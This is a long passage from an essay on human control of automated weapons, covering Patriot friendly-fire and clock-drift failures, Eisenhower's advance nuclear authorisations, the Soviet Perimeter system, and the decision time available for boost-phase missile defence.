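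A nuclear warning system has a commander present during the event, but usually not one who approved the settings a few months earlier, watched them run in the same surroundings and can replace them the same day. The officer who judges a warning at NORAD uses sensors and software that other people designed, sometimes decades earlier. That officer also oversees a single national system, whereas a cruiser's captain can ask another ship what its radar shows. The frigate USS Sides was tracking Flight 655 at the same time as the Vincennes, and the frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless. That information might have prevented the attack, but nobody used it.

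John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, told Scharre that Aegis sailors benefit from using their system every day around the world, which gives them constant and objective feedback on their performance. Nuclear warning crews regularly see real rockets, because countries test missiles and launch satellites, but they get much less experience of deciding what to do about an apparent attack. Exercises can give nuclear commanders feedback only on how they performed against an invented scenario.

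Nuclear forces also have no real engagements to learn from. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and began fifteen training initiatives, but nuclear organisations must learn from false alarms and accidents that stopped short of disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied that history expecting to find high reliability. As Scharre recounts, Sagan reluctantly concluded that it gave stronger support to the opposite theory, that serious accidents are inevitable in such systems.

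The difference in weapons matters most. Aegis mainly defends a ship that may sink within a minute, and the crew can destroy its own missiles in flight. This justifies a readiness to fire that would be indefensible with nuclear ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall or destroy after launch. That readiness is still dangerous with a defensive weapon, as when the Vincennes killed 290 people.

The Navy's method of testing its rules could be useful for nuclear warning, because it does not depend on the weapon. Engineers could run a new alarm threshold on live sensor data without connecting it to any alarm, much as a ship's crew tests doctrine with the key at red. After a year they would know roughly how often the threshold produced false alarms in peacetime, but not how it would perform in a war or whether it would detect a real attack.

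## Patriot batteries in 1991 and 2003: design assumptions and crews who trusted the machine

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and short-range missiles, and its crews have less say over its rules than Aegis crews. An Aegis captain approves doctrine statements a few months before using them. Programmers in the United States wrote Patriot's criteria for distinguishing missiles from aeroplanes, and the soldiers who took it to war against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 mostly had to accept them. A Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 Americans in 1991, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

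### From echo to symbol

A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station where the crew sits. Six batteries usually form a battalion, whose command post coordinates them. The radar sends out pulses, and the computer joins successive echoes into a track with an altitude, speed and direction. The computer then compares the track with stored descriptions of different threats.

One such threat is the tactical ballistic missile, such as the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991, which follows a high arc to a target a few hundred kilometres away. Another is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals and so threatens the battery itself. The software is also more likely to classify an aircraft as hostile if it doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew sees this classification as a symbol on a screen.

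The crew's options then depend on the mode. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is on the loop. An operator can still abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode leaves very few points at which a person can influence an engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic as trading control to the computer.

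The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this level of automation suited Safeguard. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, so in 1991 crews switched to automatic to engage Scuds.

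### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War the Army kept batteries beside air bases and ports to protect them from Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound, and some crews left the equipment running for days. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes how running for days affected the system's clock.

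Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's position, the computer converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer stored it in only 24 bits. The stored value was slightly too small, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The clock was 0.0034 seconds slow after an hour (36,000 ticks) and 0.3433 seconds slow after 100 hours (3.6 million ticks).

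A third of a second mattered because of how the radar tracked a target. After the first detection, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to calculate where it should appear next. The system ignored echoes from outside the area around that position, called the range gate, and an echo inside it confirmed that the object was a Scud. When the clock was wrong, the range gate was in the wrong place, and the error grew steadily.

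| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed the auditors give elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track a Scud. The Army's Patriot office said the system lost a Scud once the window had moved by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours.

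The battery protecting Dhahran air base in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached on 25 February. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky, and the battery did not fire. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The crew had no track to approve, so keeping a human in the loop would not have helped.

Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, Israeli forces had warned the Army that data recorded from their own Patriots showed the window shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against attaching recorders because they feared this might shut the system down. Army officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February, but they considered the Israeli case unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They also did not use the data to calculate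 when the system would stop tracking Scuds altogether, which by simple proportion was after 20 hours.

On 21 February the Patriot office told users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a correction was on its way. The message didn't define "very long". A crew that knew the limit could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Wartime transport was difficult to arrange, so the new software didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February.

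The original assumption about running time was sensible for a mobile battery in Europe. It became dangerous when the Army changed how it used Patriot, and officials then relied on much the same assumption when they decided how urgent the warning was. For nine days a corrected version existed while a battery in combat used the old one. (Nuclear warning centres have had their own trouble with configuration control, the rules on which version is in use and who may change it.)

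### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The 2003 shootings involved classification errors. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile killed both crew members of a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

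The programmers had set very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

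The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding air traffic.

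US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also blamed the criteria, which it thought should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. It thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

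### The F-16, 24 March 2003

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other crew had mistaken the Tornado for, and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot may have taken the Patriot radar for an Iraqi one.

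It is unclear how Patriot had classified the F-16 or how long anyone had to respond. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, in which case nobody was at the screen to intervene. That account is somewhat uncertain, because an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) attributed the lack of casualties instead to the radar's distance from the rest of the battery. A Central Command spokesman told Fox News, in *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, that everyone involved had acted "according to their training".

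### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned the launchers to ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings on the downing of a Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The jet was flying back to its carrier when a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion command post also designated the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery reported a missile heading towards it. Each report made the other crews more confident. The command post ordered a launch, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

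Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor's own seeker locked on to the F/A-18 because there was no missile to hit.

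The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed because both used the same kind of radar and the same software, whereas nuclear warning systems check infrared satellites and radars against each other. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol suggested that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a false missile track. If this guess is right, the second radar may have helped cause the error it appeared to confirm.

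### Trust, training and long hours of watching

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly fire. The encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) mode performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

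Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootings amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But real missiles were so rare that those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements by American units. A crew could therefore see Patriot classify almost every track correctly and still be wrong to assume that a track marked as a missile was one.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that many crews trusted the machine. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, which outside scientists disputed, had encouraged the Army to trust automatic mode. The Army then shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. Crews practised fixed drills,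 and the Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for people trained to such a limited standard.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Shanahan fears in nuclear command. The evidence comes from investigations after the shootings, and neither shooting is a pure example. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check IFF, and had little else to make them doubt the symbol. According to Hawley, the officer in the F/A-18 case was trying to wait and forgot, or never knew, what mode the batteries were in. Still, Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so his explanation doesn't depend only on hindsight.

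The job would have been hard even for crews with better attitudes. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens, and slow to grasp a situation when they suddenly have to take over. They also need to understand how the computer classifies objects in order to overrule it sensibly. Automation can therefore require more training, although organisations often expect it to require less.

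### What changed, and whether it was enough

After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, and Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that needed intercepting. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction prevented mistakes largely by keeping Patriot out of use.

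The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and revised the software. Instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. The Defense Science Board had also asked for more operator control and for exercises with surprises.

In 2017, Hawley did not think this was enough. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. He would keep automatic mode, which he thinks necessary against a mass missile attack, but wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust it.

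He also complains that officials consider a requirement for human control met if somebody is sitting at the console. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to use it. They did not know that the criteria were too broad, that the aircraft's IFF had failed or that a friendly flight was descending towards its base. With that knowledge, the same soldiers could probably have saved the aircraft by waiting.

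## Nuclear authority given in advance: Eisenhower's instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system

Nuclear weapons must always work on a leader's order and never go off without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that serve one aim make the other harder to achieve. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third aim, much tighter civilian control than for any other weapon.

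Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate authority in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances. Armed forces routinely do this with non-nuclear interceptors. With nuclear weapons, they do it so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the links to the forces. A commander who already has the authority can respond lawfully, because the written instructions take the place of a presidential order.

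Giving authority in advance helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when authorised, but makes it harder to ensure that they are never used without authorisation. The commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order, including any codes, since nobody may be left to supply them. The commander could therefore also issue an order that the president never authorised, and the crews who received it could not tell. Feaver and Geers conclude that the arrangement depends on the commander's integrity.

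The alternatives to pre-delegation also have problems. The normal line of succession passes authority to officials who may also be dead or out of contact, and few of them have prepared to run a nuclear war. If command passed automatically down the military hierarchy, several people might each believe they were in charge as radio links failed and recovered. Pre-delegation at least lets the president take back control when contact returns, and it costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack.

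### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States first delegated nuclear authority in advance for air defence. In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal approaches. According to the National Security Archive (2010), war plans of the period included widespread use of thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons. Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is strongest in air defence, because a defender has very little time to hit a bomber and the explosion would not be on enemy territory.

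A second authorisation, in May 1957, went much further. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 White House analysis, it added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The authorisation could not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them, which took until late 1959.

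Eisenhower supervised the drafting closely. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The National Security Archive notes that Eisenhower also did not want these commanders to pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

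The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the commander of Strategic Air Command to use nuclear weapons only "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor, and only until he could reach one of them. He could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States only against "the enemy identified as responsible", and had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

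Lay's analysis shows how hard it was to define an attack. The draft described a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the country or its main forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether, during a war in the Middle East, the craft might belong to a country in the region. He also pointed out that a commander who used long-range weapons to defend himself against forces inside Soviet territory might in effect be retaliating against the Soviet Union.

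### What commanders still had to judge

Even the final wording left the commander to decide whether an assault was "major", which country was responsible and how long to keep trying to reach Washington before acting.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* is the most specific on this last question. It required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communications were impossible. In the surviving text, a loss of communications could therefore count as evidence of an attack, although censors have removed nearby passages that may have set further conditions. The commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

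By 1964 the instructions distinguished four situations, which the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy summarised for President Lyndon Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
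| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea or in the air |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

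The first two rows reflect Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. In the last row, a general whose headquarters was about to fall had to decide how many more minutes to spend trying to get through.

Some commanders might have interpreted such wording broadly. Feaver and Geers recount that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The published parts of the later instructions did not permit that.

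### The 1968 revision and after

Presidents kept the instructions in force for years with little change. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), Eisenhower's staff showed John F. Kennedy the book of advance authorisations the day before his inauguration in 1961. Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed.

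In October 1968 Johnson's advisers warned him of a serious flaw in the instructions, by then codenamed Furtherance. If the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China (*Notes of the President's Meeting*, 1968). Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, pointed out that an attack might be accidental. He recommended allowing a limited response, against one country rather than both, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old rule, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

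It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. Bundy's summary four years earlier mentions retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly exempt China, and asks why nobody had corrected this sooner. Johnson had understood the 1964 version to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Three presidents may therefore have kept a rule that could have led a commander to attack a country that had done nothing. Secrecy probably made this more likely, since even the people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not discuss pre-delegation.

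The later record is less complete. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the authority. But Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that versions of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably still existed. The US government has not said publicly whether any of it remains.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union feared the same kind of attack and automated part of its response. Its system, Perimeter, is often called the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that it went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich had worked to perfect it.

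Two accounts supply most of the technical detail. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key points. The journalist Nicholas Thompson later spoke to Yarynich and others for a magazine article, Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Together they describe roughly this sequence:

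1. In a crisis, senior officials switch the system on. According to Blair, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching.
2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors find such signs, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, Thompson writes that the system shuts down.
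4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the people on duty in a protected bunker.
5. A buried antenna transmits the launch order to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
6. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles. Local crews do not have to do anything.

American intelligence watched a test of the last two steps on 13 November 1984 but at first saw nothing unusual in it. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

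### Whether a person has to act

The fourth step is the disputed one. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. Once they had confirmed that the system was switched on, that they had lost contact with the leadership and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes, they had the authority to launch. Hoffman said that Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers but decided it was too risky.

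Blair describes a smaller role for the crew. He agrees that a small team had to be present, but only for "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automatic. If that is right, the crew could perhaps have stopped a launch by refusing to work, but deciding whether to launch was not part of their job.

Two Soviet insiders contradict each other more directly in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews that an American contractor carried out for the Pentagon. In 1992 Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would respond to light, radioactivity and pressure by launching every remaining missile, without anyone having to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that the system was not on and that the military would activate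 it only in a crisis.

The following year Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for more than thirty years, said that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger. His superiors accepted it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized". Hines and colleagues report that Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system existed.

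The two men agree about the sensors and the command rockets but disagree about what connected them. The most likely explanation is that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic trigger and the military put a version with a crew into service. Surikov and Hoffman both support this, but it rests on memories, and Korobushin was well placed to know. We can also learn little from it about the system today. Yarynich told Thompson that it was continually being upgraded, and Russian Defense Policy quotes Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, as saying that it still works and has improved.

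### The argument that Perimeter reduces pressure

Soviet commanders feared an American first strike and prepared to launch on warning. Korobushin said satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that the military did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. A launch order took 13 seconds to reach the silos and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready, so the leadership had less than 13 minutes to decide.

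Instead of launching on a warning, a leader can switch on Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning is real. If it is false, nothing explodes and the system does not fire, but if it is true, retaliation follows even if everyone in the Kremlin is dead. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch early. American pre-delegation could reassure a president similarly.

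This is a good argument in principle. Making a decision beforehand gives people more time during the event, a use of control in advance that the Aegis and Patriot cases do not show. But there is little evidence that it worked. Korobushin said that Soviet planners based all their calculations on launching before the enemy's warheads arrived. Surikov said that the basic Soviet preference was to strike first, because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. A launch order also helps only if there are missiles left to receive it, and Yesin conceded that few would survive an American first strike.

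### False conditions, secrecy and sabotage

Perimeter's tests could all come out positive without an American attack. The sensors can detect a nuclear explosion but cannot identify whose weapon it was. In 2007, Slate raised the possibility of a terrorist bomb or an accident. Also requiring a loss of contact makes an error less likely, but one explosion near Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut off contact. Korobushin's reply about earthquakes is reassuring only for ordinary times. Officials would switch the system on in a crisis, when weapons accidents and communication failures are also more likely, and Blair expected the risk of an accidental launch to rise then.

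A limited nuclear strike would be another difficult case. If it happened to destroy the links to the General Staff, Perimeter would order the launch of everything that remained. That was consistent with Soviet policy, under which, according to Korobushin, planners never considered selective strikes. Johnson's advisers removed the same inflexibility from the American instructions in 1968.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator. One explanation is that the Soviets feared sabotage, since an enemy who knew where the radio station and command rockets were, or how the sensors worked, might disable them before attacking. Thompson prefers the explanation that Perimeter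 was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, so only they needed to know about it. Feaver and Geers describe a similar trade-off for pre-delegation, in which publishing some information helps deter an enemy but publishing too much helps the enemy defeat the arrangement.

Secrecy also has a drawback that neither explanation covers. An American president who did not know about Perimeter could not take it into account when deciding, for example, whether to attack Soviet command posts in a limited war.

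### A proposal for an American "dead hand"

The United States had most of the parts for an automatic system. Thompson writes that it deployed its own command rockets and built a worldwide network of seismic and radiation sensors, but never joined them together because it feared accidents.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might now have to build something similar to Perimeter. They worried that cruise missiles that are hard to detect and hypersonic missiles that might arrive six minutes after launch may soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the president could choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and direct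 the forces to carry it out.

They acknowledged that AI had often failed, and that a learning system could not improve through repeated nuclear conflicts as a program can through repeated games of Go. They also considered three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and new missiles that would put Russia and China under the same time pressure. They said their main concern was that the existing modernisation plan solved nothing, whichever option the government chose.

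The proposal drew immediate criticism. Field (2019) pointed to its eerie similarities with the Soviet system in *Strangelove redux*, and O’Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American version "should remain a dead issue".

The proposal is worse than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership before it acts, so a false radar track cannot set it off. Lowther and McGiffin stress that their system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it could fire before anything had exploded and while the president was alive and reachable. It would automate launch on warning, whereas the best argument for Perimeter is that it makes launch on warning unnecessary. Forces that can survive an attack are a better answer to the fear of losing the leadership or the silos, and the United States already has submarines at sea. Making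 those forces and their communications more robust would be expensive, as Lowther and McGiffin say of their own first option, but it would not require anyone to predict what kind of attack deserved what response.

### A delegate and a machine

An American commander with Eisenhower's instructions and an automatic trigger of the kind Surikov described would both act on a decision leaders had made earlier, but they differ in what they can do with the conditions attached to that decision.

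| Question | American commander, 1959 | Perimeter's bunker crew | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has there been a nuclear attack? | Weighs reports from any source | Checks the sensor evidence | Checks the sensor evidence |
| Is the leadership out of reach? | Tries every available channel | Sees that the links are dead | Detects that the links are dead |
| Who attacked? | Must identify the enemy | No reported check | No reported check |
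| Can it hold fire? | Yes | Probably | Not once the conditions are met |

Suppose that during a tense week a warhead explodes by accident at a base and the blast destroys the main communications centre. Both conditions for the automatic trigger would be met. A commander could notice that there had been only one explosion, that no radar had seen a missile and that civilian radio stations elsewhere were still broadcasting. He could conclude that this was not what the president had meant by an attack, even if it fitted the wording of the instructions. The instruction to guard against "accident or misinformation" makes sense only for someone who can look beyond the listed conditions. To follow it, a machine would need another list, of accidents, which could include only those its designers had thought of.

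Interpreting events can also make things worse. LeMay could interpret them too, and a trigger that responds only to explosions would at least not have fired in response to aircraft gathering on a runway.

The bunker crew's role is closer to the machine's than to the commander's. As Hoffman describes their job, they receive the same few facts that the automatic version would have used and have no obvious way to find out more. Thompson points out that soldiers train to follow checklists. The crew therefore mainly add the ability to refuse, which protects against a false alarm only if they suspect one. The possibility that they will refuse also weakens the guarantee of retaliation that was meant to keep leaders calm. Yarynich, who had made Perimeter work, told Thompson "I cannot say if I would push the button" when asked what he would do if he were alone in the bunker.

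## Missile defence of the United States, from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Its boldest idea was to destroy Soviet missiles within minutes of launch using weapons in orbit. The United States never deployed such weapons, but in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new attempt, soon named Golden Dome. As with the Soviet Perimeter system, leaders would have to decide a good deal in advance because nobody would have time to do so during an attack. Unlike Perimeter, these weapons would be used to shoot missiles down, so a mistake might seem much less serious.

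A defender can attack a long-range missile during any of three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines are burning. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for twenty or thirty minutes, possibly among decoys. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute. The boost phase is attractive because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released any decoys, but attacking then leaves people the least time to make decisions.

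### The boost-phase time budget

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timing for North Korea's Hwasong-18. The missile uses solid fuel, which burns faster than liquid fuel, and its engines run for about 170 seconds.

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) explain in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that thick cloud can hide a rocket from a satellite until it has climbed to about seven kilometres, which takes a solid-fuelled missile some 30 seconds. The rocket then appears as a bright spot, but so do jet aircraft and large fires. The computer has to follow the spot for another 15 seconds to establish that it is a large rocket and roughly where it is heading before it can aim an interceptor.

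An interceptor aimed at the booster must hit it slightly before the engines stop. The hit usually leaves the warhead intact, so the interceptor has to strike before the missile is going fast enough for the warhead to reach the United States.

| Event | Seconds after launch |
|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 30 |
| Earliest possible shot | 45 |
| Shot after 30 seconds of assessment | 75 |
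| Latest interception that also protects Alaska | 145 |
| Latest interception that protects most of the other states | 165 |
| Engines burn out | 170 |

An interceptor fired at the first opportunity therefore has at most 120 seconds to reach its target, and any time people spend deciding whether to fire reduces its flight time. The study assumes an interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity and reaches four kilometres a second in about 40 seconds. By simple arithmetic, it travels roughly 400 kilometres in 120 seconds but only 280 in 90. Taking 30 seconds to decide halves the area each interceptor can protect, so the defence needs about twice as many interceptors. The American Physical Society's more detailed calculation gives a somewhat larger increase.

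| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The numbers are so large because most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They are minimums, since they assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) gives slightly higher figures and adds that a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. An attacker could also build faster-burning missiles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair) cites the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a 100-second burn is possible. Against such a missile,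 an interceptor that waited 30 seconds for a decision would have 25 seconds left to fly.

The physicists intend the thirty seconds for checking whether the object is a long-range missile, another kind of rocket or a deception, and whether the defence's own equipment is working. A president would not have time to join a conference call, but a duty officer might be able to confirm or reject what a screen showed, in half the time the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. Allowing even thirty seconds would take 2,000 more interceptors against a single Hwasong-18.

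Better sensors might provide some extra seconds, but designers could use that time to shrink the constellation instead of allowing more human judgment. Stein and colleagues consider a system that fires 15 seconds after a missile launch, which would need far fewer interceptors but leave no time for a human decision. They infer that the Congressional Budget Office assumed roughly that delay in a recent study. If so, its estimate already depends on the system firing without a human decision.

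### The Senate hearing of 1984

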